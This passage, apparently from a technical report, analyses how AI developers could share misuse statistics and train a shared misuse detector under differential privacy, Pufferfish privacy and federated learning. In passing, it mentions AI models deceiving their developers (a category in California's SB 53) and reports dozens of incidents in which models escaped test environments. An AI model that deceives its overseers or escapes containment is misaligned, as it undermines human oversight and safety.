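One possible remedy is to use a random 90 of the 100 firms, so that each firm can say its figure may have been left out. Clark and colleagues reject this because the figures from 90 firms predict the other ten very well. Among six developers, leaving one out at random would increase the noise by about 7%, because the sensitivity of the average rises from 1/6 to 1/5, which outweighs the slightly higher epsilon that the random choice allows.

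They prefer to change the question, such as by counting how many firms have patched more than half of their systems. If the count is zero, each firm can still say that it patched 49%. With 100 firms and an epsilon of 1, the count has an error of about ±3 and is still useful. With six developers, ±3 is again half the possible range. If the true count were three, the rounded result would be three only about 39% of the time. Using more bins would make this worse because each bin would contain fewer developers.

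A coarse question can still give a useful answer if the developers ask it only once. Suppose they ask whether most of them saw malware accounts increase this year, and five of the six did. At an epsilon of 1, the published count would be above three about 93% of the time. If they asked every month and split the same epsilon equally across the 12 months, each count would be above three only about 58% of the time, which is close to chance.

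In a later draft with the same title, *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark, Garfinkel and claffy also suggest publishing the median. A median of 0 shows that at least half the firms have patched nothing, but not whether the rest have patched anything. However, one developer can change the median of six figures by up to 0.5, three times as much as it can change the average, so ordinary Laplace noise would have to be three times as large.

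### Noise set by an assessment of harm

Lastly, Clark and colleagues suggest starting from the harm a release could do, choosing enough noise to prevent it, and calculating epsilon afterwards. They question whether a publisher always has to plan for an observer who knows every figure but one. In their example with 100 firms, someone who lacked two figures would learn almost nothing about either.

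The six developers might decide on this basis to accept errors of ±0.1 in their average failure rate, which corresponds to an epsilon of 5. This could be a sensible choice for a single survey. A competitor knows only its own rate, so it would learn roughly how the other five did on average.

Over repeated releases, the assessment can fail even if no one has inside knowledge. Suppose one of six developers leaves the exchange. A reader can estimate its rate by multiplying the last average before it left by six and the first average afterward by five, then subtracting the second result from the first. The error is about ±0.7 using one month's average from before and one from after, and falls to about ±0.2 using twelve months on each side if rates stay steady.

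An aggregator that has assessed the harm from one release still has no rule for adding up the harm from twelve. It can add the epsilons, but the total for twelve monthly averages would be 60, too high to guarantee anything useful. If the aggregator added more noise whenever the average was extreme, the noise level would reveal that the average was extreme, and there might be no epsilon to add. According to the later draft, noise chosen outside differential privacy has no formal guarantee, and judging harm pragmatically is "fraught with failure". The method suits an occasional survey much better than a regular series.

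### How statistical agencies protect businesses

Government statisticians have long faced the problem of hiding large firms. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) examine US employment and wage figures that cover more than 10 million workplaces. They explain that the noise needed to hide a workplace as large as Disneyland Resort would make many of the statistics useless.

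The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore withholds figures that reveal too much. Under one test, the p% rule, an agency withholds a total if the second-largest firm could use it to estimate the largest firm's figure to within p%. Suppose the six developers caught 2,500, 1,000, 300, 100, 60 and 40 phishing accounts. The second developer can subtract its own 1,000 from the total and conclude that the largest count is at most 3,000, which is 20% above the true count. The aggregator could publish the total if p were 10 but would have to withhold it if p were 25.

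As with Clio's thresholds, readers may recover a withheld figure by subtraction. The Bureau has to withhold more figures to prevent this, and over 60% of the 3.6 million figures in its tables are missing. Even so, Webb and colleagues warn that one state could publish extra figures that let someone work out another state's missing ones.

Another common method multiplies figures by random factors. The think tank EIG explains in *a new threat to economic data* that agencies add noise to figures for counties where an industry has only five or ten businesses, and argues that slightly inaccurate data are better than none. But Webb and colleagues find that multiplying by random factors protects small workplaces too little and distorts large totals.

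Their own framework lets officials choose how wide a range of values should remain hard to tell apart, with different ranges for large and small workplaces. A simple version might help the six developers, who could decide in advance to hide any change of up to 90 accounts in a developer's count. At an epsilon of 1, the phishing total would have an error of ±270, or just under 7%. Readers would find it hard to tell whether a developer had caught 900 accounts or 990, but could still detect a fall from 900 to 300. This compromise also works only for rare releases, because twelve tables sharing the same epsilon would each have an error of about ±3,240.

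### A single dangerous case

Safety teams may care most about a single event, such as one account getting real help towards a biological weapon. Sharing data to reveal that event conflicts directly with the definition of differential privacy, even when the unit of protection is only one account.

Suppose the aggregator's alarm for such cases goes off by mistake in 1% of weeks. With an epsilon of 0.1 and no delta, one real case can raise the chance of an alarm only from 1% to about 1.1%. At an epsilon of 1, the limit is 2.7%. Catching 90% of real cases would require an epsilon of at least 4.5, whatever noise is used. The spike alarms described earlier worked because they looked for dozens of extra accounts.

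Gaikwad (2025), in *AlignDP*, claims to protect rare values in records of language-model use with an epsilon of effectively zero. The system counts a value as rare if it has a share of less than 1%. It randomises common values with RAPPOR and relies on a theorem about independent records to protect rare ones. If a value has a true share of μ, the threshold is α and there are n records, the theorem says that the chance of telling this value from other rare ones is at most

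e^(−2n(α − μ)²)

The paper's toy simulation has 1,000 users, a threshold of 1%, and rare values with a share of 0.25% each. With these numbers, the limit is about 89%, which is hardly any protection. Lowering it to 1% would take about 41,000 users.

The theorem also concerns the wrong quantity. It builds on a standard inequality that limits how far a value's share in a sample is likely to stray from its true share, not how much the output reveals about a single record. In the paper's formal description, the system outputs a rare value unchanged, so the value appears only if someone's record contains it. An epsilon of zero would require each output to be just as likely whatever the record contained, and the system as described has no finite epsilon. The notes on the code instead describe a program that releases only counts and bounds for rare values. If those counts are exact, they still rise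 by one when a new case arrives.

The simulation doesn't support the claim, because the attacker seems to have learned something about the rare shares. Gaikwad takes the attacker's average error of about 0.001 after ten or more queries as evidence that the values stayed hidden, but always guessing zero would have given an error of 0.0025. Gaikwad acknowledges that the analysis treats fields separately, although a rare name and a rare address may identify someone together. The share of a new kind of misuse is also unknown, so it can't be compared with the threshold.

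### Disclosing rare cases directly

Developers can instead describe a single dangerous case to each other under a contract, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do with vulnerabilities and threats. The contract can specify who may read a report, what they may use it for and when they must delete it. The reporting developer can remove the customer's identity if the recipients only need to know how the attack worked. The recipients can then look for the same attack on their own platforms.

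This protection depends on people keeping their promises. A leaked report can expose everything in it, and a competitor that reads it keeps what it learned even if a court punishes the leak. Direct disclosure therefore makes most sense when the danger is serious and a few recipients can act on the details.

The developers should decide in advance which categories they will report this way and leave those categories out of every weekly table. Removing a category only in weeks with a case would reveal that a case had occurred, as with the special malware tables discussed earlier.

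### California's anonymised summaries

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES accepts reports through a confidential portal (linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests.

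The law also requires a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it doesn't define "anonymized", require noise or set a minimum number of firms.

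Few firms are likely to appear in these reports, because the duty applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models had exceeded this threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, but it expected other major developers to cross it soon.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Pho (2026) says in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI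 hack. The first yearly report could therefore contain very few incidents, or none.

Suppose an anonymized summary lists two incidents involving a loss of control, one of them during internal use. A developer that reported one of them could probably guess which competitor was responsible for the other. A journalist who had already covered one of the incidents could match it to the summary. If the summary lists no incidents, it reveals that every developer's count is zero. Leaving out names doesn't prevent any of this or limit what a reader can infer by combining the summary with other information.

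Adding noise would not solve the problem either. Even if the office protected only single incidents, an epsilon of 1 would produce errors of ±3, so the Legislature would learn almost nothing from a count of two. The office could instead leave out details that serve no public purpose and warn developers that readers may be able to identify them.

The same few firms will also appear in a second yearly report, in which the Attorney General must give anonymised and aggregated information about employees' reports. Being identified could harm an employee more than a company. If the summary describes a concern that only a small team knew about, the employer may be able to work out who raised it.

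*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If those states published their own summaries under different reporting rules, readers could compare the summaries to narrow down who had reported an incident. In November, California's government recommended expanding incident reporting after dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). More reports would make a single incident harder to pick out, but only a few developers could have reported it.

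## Reports that are linked to one another

Differential privacy makes no assumption about where the data come from, so its bound, and every composition theorem built on it, holds whether the accounts act independently or all follow one person's orders. But the bound limits only the effect of adding or removing one account. If 40 accounts contain the same fact, the published data can still reveal it, even though each account's own contribution is hidden.

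Suppose a fraud ring runs 40 phishing accounts, and in any week the developers catch either all of them or none. An observer wants to know whether they caught one particular account. Removing that account alone would change the phishing count by only 1, but the observer knows that if the developers had missed it, they would have missed the other 39 too. The observer is comparing two datasets that differ in 40 accounts, so epsilon is 40 times as large, or 4, just as it was 12 times as large for a customer with 12 accounts. Researchers call this rule group privacy. After one weekly table, an observer who was 50% sure that the developers had caught the account could become about 98% sure, and one who was 1% sure could become 36% sure.

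If the release has a delta, the delta for a group of k accounts is

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For 40 accounts at an epsilon of 0.1, that is about 510 times the delta for one account.

A real attacker would come fairly close to the limit in this case, because noise of scale 10 is small next to a jump of 40. An observer who knows the number of other phishing accounts can check whether the published figure is more than 20 above it, and would be right about 93% of the time. Accuracy could rise above 99% if the ring stayed active for five weeks. Spreading the accounts evenly over all 20 categories would lower the accuracy from one table to about 67%. The Gaussian tables with a yearly epsilon of 1 per account give more protection at first, but the observer would still be right 74% of the time after one table and 98% after ten.

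### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala generalized this problem in a 2011 paper, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Any useful release must let readers tell some datasets apart. The weekly table, for example, lets them tell 3,000 phishing accounts from 4,000. In a world where the count is always one of those two numbers, and one person's secret determines which, the table reveals that secret. The same argument applies to any other useful method, with a different pair of datasets. No useful method can therefore protect every secret in every possible world, so anyone who promises to prevent inferences about a secret has to rule out some worlds.

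It is unrealistic for one person's secret to change a thousand accounts, but less extreme cases exist. Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, describe a very contagious flu in a community whose members all live together. At any time, almost everyone has it or almost no one does. If the community has 100 members and a health office publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise of scale 10, a reader can tell an outbreak from its absence more than 99% of the time, and so learns whether Alice is ill.

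Yang-Zhao and Ng conclude that differential privacy can hide whether Alice was in the sample, but not always whether she has the flu. They prove that her presence in the sample stays protected over repeated samples, whatever an attacker believes about how the flu spreads. The distinction is less reassuring for a misuse table, because being in the data is itself the secret. Their proof also assumes that each person is selected for the sample independently, but developers that find one account in a fraud ring will often use it to find the rest.

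### Attacks on linked training data

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) measured how links between records affect membership inference against machine-learning models. It scored each attack by its advantage, the share of training records it correctly flags minus the share of other records it wrongly flags. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

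Earlier experiments drew the training records independently from one population. The experimenter then flipped a coin and gave the attacker either a training record or a fresh record from the same population. For this case, Humphries and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This is about 0.05 at an epsilon of 0.1 and 0.46 at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 10 it is almost 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

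Their own experiment has several populations, such as the patients of different hospitals. The experimenter picks one at random, trains the model on n records from it, and draws the non-members from the others. The attacker knows what each population looks like but not which one the experimenter picked. Without the model, the attacker can only guess, because a record from any population is equally likely to be a member. Access to the model can help the attacker work out which population it was trained on.

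The old bound fails here because learning whether the tested record is a member also gives information about all the other records. In the extreme case, every record within a population is identical. If the tested record is a member, the entire training set consists of copies of it, and if it is not, all n records differ from it. The attacker therefore compares datasets that differ in n records, and group privacy gives a factor of up to e^(nε). With 10,000 records and an ε of 0.1, the exponent is 1,000.

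Humphries and colleagues then attacked small neural networks trained on six public datasets, using existing attacks that did not use the links. The simplest attack flags a record as a member if the model's error on it is low. For each test, they shuffled the members and non-members together, drew new sets of the same sizes, and repeated the attack for comparison.

| Data | Members | Non-members | Advantage |
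|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census) | One artificial cluster | The other cluster | Close to 1 from ε = 1 |
| Compas (criminal defendants) | One artificial cluster | The other cluster | About 1 at ε = 10 |
| Adult | Skewed by gender or education | Balanced | Usually rises with the skew, but can be negative |
| Heart patients | One of four hospitals | The other three | Significantly above shuffled data |
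| Portuguese pupils | One school | Another school | Above shuffled data |
| Texas hospital stays | One health region | All other regions | Modestly above shuffled data |
| Two extracts from the US census | One extract | The other (Adult) | Considerably above shuffled data |

The first row violates the old bound most clearly, since an advantage close to 1 at an epsilon of 1 is about twice what the bound allows. The Compas result is less informative because the bound at an epsilon of 10 is also about 1. The clusters were an artificial worst case, because an algorithm had sorted the records to make the two groups differ as much as possible.

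The records in the gender test were less strongly linked. A model trained only on women's records with an epsilon of 0.01 leaked about as much as one trained on a balanced set with no privacy protection. When at least three quarters of the training records were men's, the attack could do worse than guessing, because income was easier to predict from women's records and the attack mistook the women outside the training set for members.

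In the last row, two research groups had prepared data from the same census in different ways, and that alone helped the attacks, even though there was no obvious difference between the people. Training with differential privacy reduced the leak very little, even at small epsilons. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training set, because the noise in each training step shrinks as the number of records grows.

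These attacks probably recognised groups more than individual records. In the gender test, the models were about as accurate on fresh records with the same skew as on the training records. An attack that looks for low error would therefore flag many women who were never in the training set. The models also seemed to generalise well on the fresh records, so a developer that tested only on such records could underestimate the risk.

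Recognising the group can still do harm. A model trained at one hospital might reveal that someone was probably a patient there. If one developer's reports look different from the others', a misuse detector trained on them might likewise reveal which developer had caught a campaign. This is an inference from the hospital data, and no one appears to have tested it on misuse reports.

The experiments are old, and the networks were tiny by current standards, but later work supports the main point. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) gives another example of a differentially private release revealing a lot about single entries because the entries are correlated. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) strengthens attacks by exploiting dependencies between the memberships of different records.

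*Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), citing Humphries and colleagues, concludes that a successful attack in an audit gives a lower bound on epsilon only if members and non-members are interchangeable before training. If an auditor took the members from one campaign and the non-members from another, the attack could succeed by telling the campaigns apart, and the lower bound could be too high.

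*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) is more sceptical of membership attacks in general. Unless the training data cover a whole population, a person can claim that the record an attacker found belongs to someone similar. This defence would be weak for the fraud ring, because once readers know that the developers caught every account in it, no member can claim that theirs was missed.

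### What one person's data can change

Many researchers reply that differential privacy never promised to prevent inferences from other people's data. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, make this reply precise. Suppose Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both answers carry information about her health. If a scientist changed Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both answers might change, and the effect on the result could be twice what epsilon allows for one answer. But if Ada only changes the answer she submits, Byron's stays the same.

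Tschantz and colleagues write an intervention of the second kind as do(D₁ = d), meaning that someone sets Ada's entry to d and leaves every other entry alone. If O is the published result, differential privacy guarantees that

Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d′)]

This holds no matter how the entries are related. They also prove the converse, that a procedure satisfying this inequality for every possible population is differentially private. The inequality can fail if one replaces do(D₁ = d) with "an observer learns that D₁ = d", because Ada's entry is also evidence about Byron's. A guarantee about what observers learn requires assuming either that the entries are independent or that the observer already knows all the other entries.

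On this account, the long dispute over whether differential privacy "assumes independence" comes from confusing causation with correlation. Both sides accept the same theorems but want different guarantees. Differential privacy limits the effect of a person's data, which is what one side wants, but the other wants a limit on what anyone can learn about the person. Tschantz and colleagues connect this to Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets *from* you, which you decide whether to hand over, and secrets *about* you, which may also be visible in other people's data.

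This reading also changes which observer can learn the most from the table. When accounts are independent, it is someone who knows about all the others. In the fraud ring, someone who knows about the other 39 accounts has little left to learn, so the table can shift their odds by a factor of at most e^0.1. For someone who knows only that the 40 accounts belong together, the factor can be up to e^4. Noise that protects an account against the best-informed insider may therefore fail to protect it against an outsider.

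The causal guarantee is useful in a survey because it helps Ada decide whether to take part. The owner of a suspended account has no such choice. The developer decides, and it may decide about the whole ring in one investigation. That decision has the same effect as adding 40 accounts, so its epsilon is 4 even on the causal reading.

### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish privacy, a framework in which the publisher states its assumptions about how the data arise. The publisher lists pairs of secrets that observers should not be able to tell apart, such as "the developers caught this account" and "they did not". It also lists the probability distributions that an observer might believe in, including any links between records. A release M satisfies Pufferfish privacy with parameter ε if, for every listed pair of secrets s and s′, every listed distribution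 θ and every output o,

Pr[M(data) = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data) = o | s′, θ]

The probabilities now reflect uncertainty about the data as well as the noise. The inequality limits how far a release can shift an observer's odds between the two secrets, including any shift that comes through other people's records. If the list contains exactly the distributions in which the records are independent, Pufferfish privacy is the same as differential privacy.

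The table below applies this to the weekly phishing count, whose Laplace noise has scale 10. It assumes that each of the other 39 accounts in the ring depends on the target account but has no further link to the rest.

| Chance of catching each other account if the target is caught / not caught | Pufferfish ε for the target | Ceiling from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 4.0 | 98% |
| 90% / 10% | 3.2 | 96% |
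| 60% / 40% | 0.9 | 71% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.1 | 52.5% |

Even the loose link in the third row makes the limit nearly nine times as high as for an independent account. Group privacy would give 4 in every row, so Pufferfish privacy can avoid a lot of unnecessary noise, provided the developers know how strong the links are.

### Zero leakage once, everything on the second release

Pufferfish privacy has a serious weakness when a publisher releases data more than once. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) construct releases that have a Pufferfish epsilon of zero the first time but can reveal the whole dataset the second time.

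One of their examples works with as few as three accounts. Suppose each account is either flagged or not, and observers think of the three statuses as independent fair coin flips. Each time it runs, the program flips a coin and publishes one of two things:

- whether account 2 has the same status as account 1, and whether account 3 does
- whether the number of flagged accounts is odd or even

Either output alone leaves the chance that any given account is flagged at exactly 50%, so the Pufferfish epsilon is zero. But if the first output shows that all three accounts have the same status, and the second shows that the number of flagged accounts is odd, then all three must be flagged. On average, an observer needs only three runs to see both kinds of output.

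This program does not satisfy differential privacy, even for the first release. Changing one account's status always changes whether the number of flagged accounts is odd, so some outputs go from possible to impossible and no finite epsilon bounds the privacy loss. Pufferfish privacy allows the program because observers' uncertainty about the other accounts takes the place of noise. The first release uses up that uncertainty, and the developers cannot renew it for the second release as they could by drawing new noise.

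Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. Protecting more secrets didn't help, since the example already protects every account's status. Adding distributions close to the publisher's best guess didn't help either. In another example, a release has a finite epsilon under a range of plausible distributions, yet reveals the secret after three runs on average. Adding every possible distribution would restore composition, but it would bring back the no-free-lunch problem and ruin the accuracy of the results.

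Adding epsilons can also give the wrong total in less extreme cases. *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition* (Zhang, Malin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under a form of Pufferfish privacy, the epsilons of separate releases do not generally add up to a valid total. The noise in two releases is independent given the full dataset, but a secret such as one account's status does not determine the rest of the data. What an observer learns about other accounts from the first release can therefore make the second more revealing.

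The exact composition theorem for differential privacy can give a total loss that is too low or too high when someone applies it to Pufferfish epsilons. Zhang and colleagues state that it underestimates the total in this setting, but it can also overestimate it. If a developer published the same exact count twice, the second copy would tell readers nothing new about any account, yet applying the theorem would add the same loss again.

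### Repair through differential privacy

Bai and colleagues prove that the collapse is avoidable only if the releases also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy, which compare the probability of each output under one dataset with its probability under another. The result applies to any conditions that ensure Pufferfish epsilons add up and that still hold after any later processing of the results. The proof covers releases without a delta and finite sets of datasets and outputs.

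They also show how to go in the other direction, starting from a differentially private release and calculating its Pufferfish epsilon. The publisher divides the data into the b entries most closely linked to the secret, including the entry that contains it, and everything else. The Pufferfish epsilon is then at most

b × ε + a(b)

The first term applies group privacy to the closely linked entries. The second, a(b), is an upper bound on how much an observer could learn about the secret from the exact values of all the remaining entries. Increasing b raises the first term and lowers the second, so the publisher can use the b that gives the smallest total.

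The second term counts only once, however many releases there are, because even a thousand noisy tables cannot reveal more through the remaining entries than the entries themselves would. This makes a large difference for loosely linked accounts. Suppose an account has four companions with the 60% / 40% link from the table above, none of the five changes status during the year, and the weekly tables have a total yearly epsilon of 1 for a single account.

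Setting b to 1 gives a yearly total of 2.6, compared with a Pufferfish epsilon of 5 when all five are treated as a group. The total is lower because seeing one companion's exact status can shift the odds by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, a loss of about 0.41, so the four companions together can add at most 1.6. With a total of 2.6, an observer who started with a 1% suspicion could reach at most 12%, compared with 60% for an epsilon of 5.

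The result depends on a good estimate of the links. If the true chances were 70% and 30%, the yearly total would be 4.4 instead of 2.6. Bai and colleagues allow for such errors by calculating a(b) from upper and lower limits on each probability. For the tightly linked fraud ring, the method does no better than group privacy, because seeing any other account reveals the target's status with certainty.

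Developers would also have to estimate links that some people are trying to hide. A hospital can study how a disease spreads through families, but a fraud ring can change how it creates and uses accounts once it learns what developers look for. Differential privacy doesn't require estimating these links, so developers could publish its epsilon as the main guarantee and add Pufferfish totals for the kinds of links they already know about.

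### Links over time

An account's records from different weeks are also linked. If an account usually keeps its status from one week to the next, the tables for weeks 25 and 27 are evidence about whether developers counted it in week 26. Observers can therefore learn more about week 26 than they could from that week's table alone, which reveals very little at an epsilon of 0.1.

Bai and colleagues work out this leak for a Markov chain, in which each week's status depends only on the week before. Suppose an account is equally likely to be counted or not in any week and keeps the same status the next week with probability p. Let λ be 2p − 1. Seeing the exact status d weeks away then reveals at most

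ln((1 + λ^d) / (1 − λ^d))

about week 26. With p at 90%, λ is 0.8. The best choice is to treat the 13 weeks around week 26 as a group, which costs 13 × 0.1, or 1.3. The nearest weeks outside the group are seven weeks away on each side and add about 0.43 each. The total is about 2.15, more than 20 times the epsilon for one week. An observer who started at 50% could reach 90% instead of 52.5%. With p at 60%, the total would be only about 0.46.

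The yearly epsilon of 5.2 already covers this leak, because it applies to everything an account does in all 52 weeks. Readers can be misled when a publisher promises protection for only one day or one month, if they take it to mean that nobody can learn what an account did during that time. The more steadily the account behaves, the less such a promise prevents others from inferring this.

### Whether to hide a campaign

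The developers could protect the fraud ring as a unit. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) describes the usual remedy for linked data, which is to increase the Laplace noise according to the strength of the links. To give the ring of 40 an epsilon of 0.1, the noise scale would have to rise from 10 to 400. That would put 95% of errors within about ±1,200, nearly a third of the 4,000 phishing accounts.

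Capping each campaign's contribution would require less noise. If a table counted at most five accounts from each campaign, errors would mostly fall within ±150, but the published totals would leave out 35 of the ring's accounts. Developers would also have to recognise a campaign before capping it, and a campaign that used several developers' models would raise the matching problem described earlier. Counting campaigns instead of accounts would keep the error at ±30, but a count with that error is useful only if there are hundreds of campaigns.

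All these methods also work against one purpose of the exchange, which is to help developers find out whether a new ring has appeared. Noise that hides 40 linked accounts also hides a new ring of that size. The developers could reasonably choose to protect single accounts and leave large campaigns visible.

But innocent accounts can be linked too. If a faulty filter flags 40 employees of one company in the same week, the table protects them no better than it protects the fraud ring. A bank that knows the employees use the same software could learn about all of them at once. The developers could reduce this risk by using their billing records to cap the number of accounts per corporate customer. Most fraud rings would still be visible, unless they had signed up as a single customer.

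## Training a shared misuse detector on uneven data

A weekly table can show a rise in phishing but not which accounts are behind it. Each developer can find those accounts by running a classifier on its own platform. The six developers could train the classifier together by federated learning, exchanging model updates without sharing their reports. Suppose the classifier sorts suspicious conversations into the 20 categories of misuse.

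### One round of private training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, describe the standard method, DP-FedAvg. In every round:

1. A server sends the participants the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each participant trains a copy on its own data for several steps, then subtracts the model it started from. The difference is its update.
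3. If the update is longer than a fixed length C, the participant clips it by multiplying it by C divided by its length.
4. The participant adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the update.
5. The server averages the noisy updates and adds the result to the model.

Some earlier methods clipped the whole model instead of the update. A model usually has a much larger norm than an update, so clipping it requires a larger threshold C and therefore more noise. Zhang and colleagues also prove that clipping whole models can prevent training from ever reaching the best solution.

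All participants receive the new model after each round, so every round is a release. For a total epsilon of 1 at a delta of one in a million, a single round needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2C on each parameter of the summed updates. If there are 300 rounds, each one needs about 73C. The developers can also observe the training process, and in the audits described earlier, attackers with that access came much closer to the theoretical limit than outsiders did.

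### Hiding a developer or hiding a report

This noise hides a participant's entire dataset. That suits phone keyboards, where there are thousands of participants and each is one person. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the server picked 80 of 1,920 participants at random in each round. Six developers would lack two advantages of such a large group.

One is random sampling. If a round has an epsilon of ε for those who take part, and each participant takes part with probability q, the epsilon falls to

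ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With q at 1 in 24, as in that experiment, an epsilon of 1 falls to about 0.07. But *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that organisations typically all join every round, which makes q equal to 1. Picking one of the six developers at random would lower the epsilon only to about 0.25 and waste the other five developers' work. The choice would also have to stay secret, because sampling gives no protection against a server that can see which participants were picked (Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut, 2021, *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*).

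The other advantage is averaging over many participants. Suppose the classifier is tiny, with only 10,000 parameters. After the server averages six updates, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12C per parameter and a total length of about 1,220C, while the average update is at most C long. Over 300 rounds, the updates could add up to at most 300C. The noise would add up to about 21,000C even after some of it cancels, so the developers could not train a useful model this way.

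Liu and colleagues recommend protecting single records within each organisation instead. For every report, a developer calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that report. The developer shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, averages all the gradients and adds noise before anything leaves the organisation. The table below assumes one such step per round.

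| What the noise hides | Participants | Length of the noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| A whole developer | 6 | 1,220C |
| A whole participant | 6,000 | 1.2C |
| One report, with 10,000 reports per developer | 6 | 0.3C |

The last row looks promising because each developer's own reports provide the large numbers. Random sampling also becomes possible again. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) studies sampling of participants, but it also describes sampling of records, which six developers can still use.

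Each developer can choose its own epsilon, and joining the exchange adds nothing to its privacy loss because its update is made private before the server or a competitor sees it. Liu and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks mostly need to protect the people in their records, and that the law may require these institutions to disclose their participation. But an account with 30 reports would still need one cap covering all its reports, and the developers would have almost no protection.

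### When developers see different kinds of misuse

Suppose five developers mostly see coding abuse, such as malware development, and the sixth runs a companion chatbot and mostly sees abuse in personal conversations. Their updates to the shared detector will point in different directions. At the best compromise, the updates cancel out, but clipping can shrink some updates more than others, so they no longer cancel out.

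Suppose the five coding developers' updates each raise one parameter by 2, and the sixth developer's update lowers it by 10, so the total is zero. If C is 2, clipping shrinks the sixth update to a decrease of 2, and the total becomes 8. Training therefore moves the model towards the five coding developers and makes it worse at recognising companion-chat abuse. More rounds don't correct this bias, because the same clipping happens in each round.

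Uneven data also cause drift. Over several steps of local training, each developer's copy moves towards what is best for that developer alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three participants and one parameter. The best shared value is 0, but the participants' own best values are 4, 0.5 and about −0.17.

| Local training per round | Result without clipping | Result with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
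| One step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Until each reaches its own best value | 1.44 | 0.67 |

Clipping makes the result worse in the first row but better in the second, where it limits the influence of the participant whose own best value is 4. Taking one step at a time avoids drift but requires more training rounds, and each additional round requires more noise to keep total epsilon the same.

Zhang and colleagues measured how clipping without noise affected the recognition of handwritten digits. They set C to half the average length of the updates. In the uneven version, each participant had about 230 examples of each of two digits and about five of each of the others. Clipping reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image model, by 0.2% on even data and 3.6% on uneven data. For ResNet-18, a more modern design, the losses were 0.02% and 0.1%, probably because its updates had more similar lengths. A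 second test, on small photos, also showed larger losses in what the paper calls the uneven case. But participants in that case had equal numbers of each type of photo and a tenth as much data, so the result is little evidence about the effect of uneven data.

In the experiment with 1,920 participants, adding noise at an epsilon of 1.5 lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only another 0.16%. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 3.8% even at an epsilon of 5, which suggests that a design that loses little accuracy from clipping may still lose a lot from noise.

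Uneven data does not change the proved epsilon, because clipping limits every contribution to C. The guarantee weakens when the developers try to recover the lost accuracy. The table starts from a plan that uses Gaussian noise, with a total epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million.

| Change to the plan | Total epsilon |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Twice as many rounds | 1.45 |
| Four times as many rounds | 2.1 |
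| C doubled, with the same noise | 2.1 |
| Noise halved | 2.1 |

Together, the last three changes would multiply the Gaussian parameter μ by eight. Each may look like ordinary tuning to an engineer, so before training starts, the aggregator should enter the number of rounds, C and the noise level in the privacy-loss ledger.

### Correcting drift and clipping

Noble and colleagues propose DP-SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects drift. Each participant keeps a running estimate of the direction in which its own data push the model, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. At every local step, the participant subtracts its own estimate and adds the server's. The companion-chat developer's copy therefore stays closer to the direction that suits all six participants. The estimates come from gradients that already contain noise, so the correction adds no privacy loss.

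Noble and colleagues prove that the error of DP-FedAvg includes a term that grows with the differences between participants, and that DP-SCAFFOLD removes this term. But the proof assumes that the clipping threshold C is larger than every gradient, so it doesn't cover the bias from clipping. In experiments with 40 to 100 participants and epsilons from about 7 to 13, DP-SCAFFOLD clearly outperformed DP-FedAvg on uneven data.

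Its accuracy was still low under stricter privacy. On very uneven artificial data with ten classes, at an epsilon of 3, Noble and colleagues calculated how many rounds the budget allowed for different amounts of local training:

| Local steps per round | Rounds allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27% |
| 5 | 488 | 46% |
| 20 | 324 | 43% |
| 40 | 72 | 22% |

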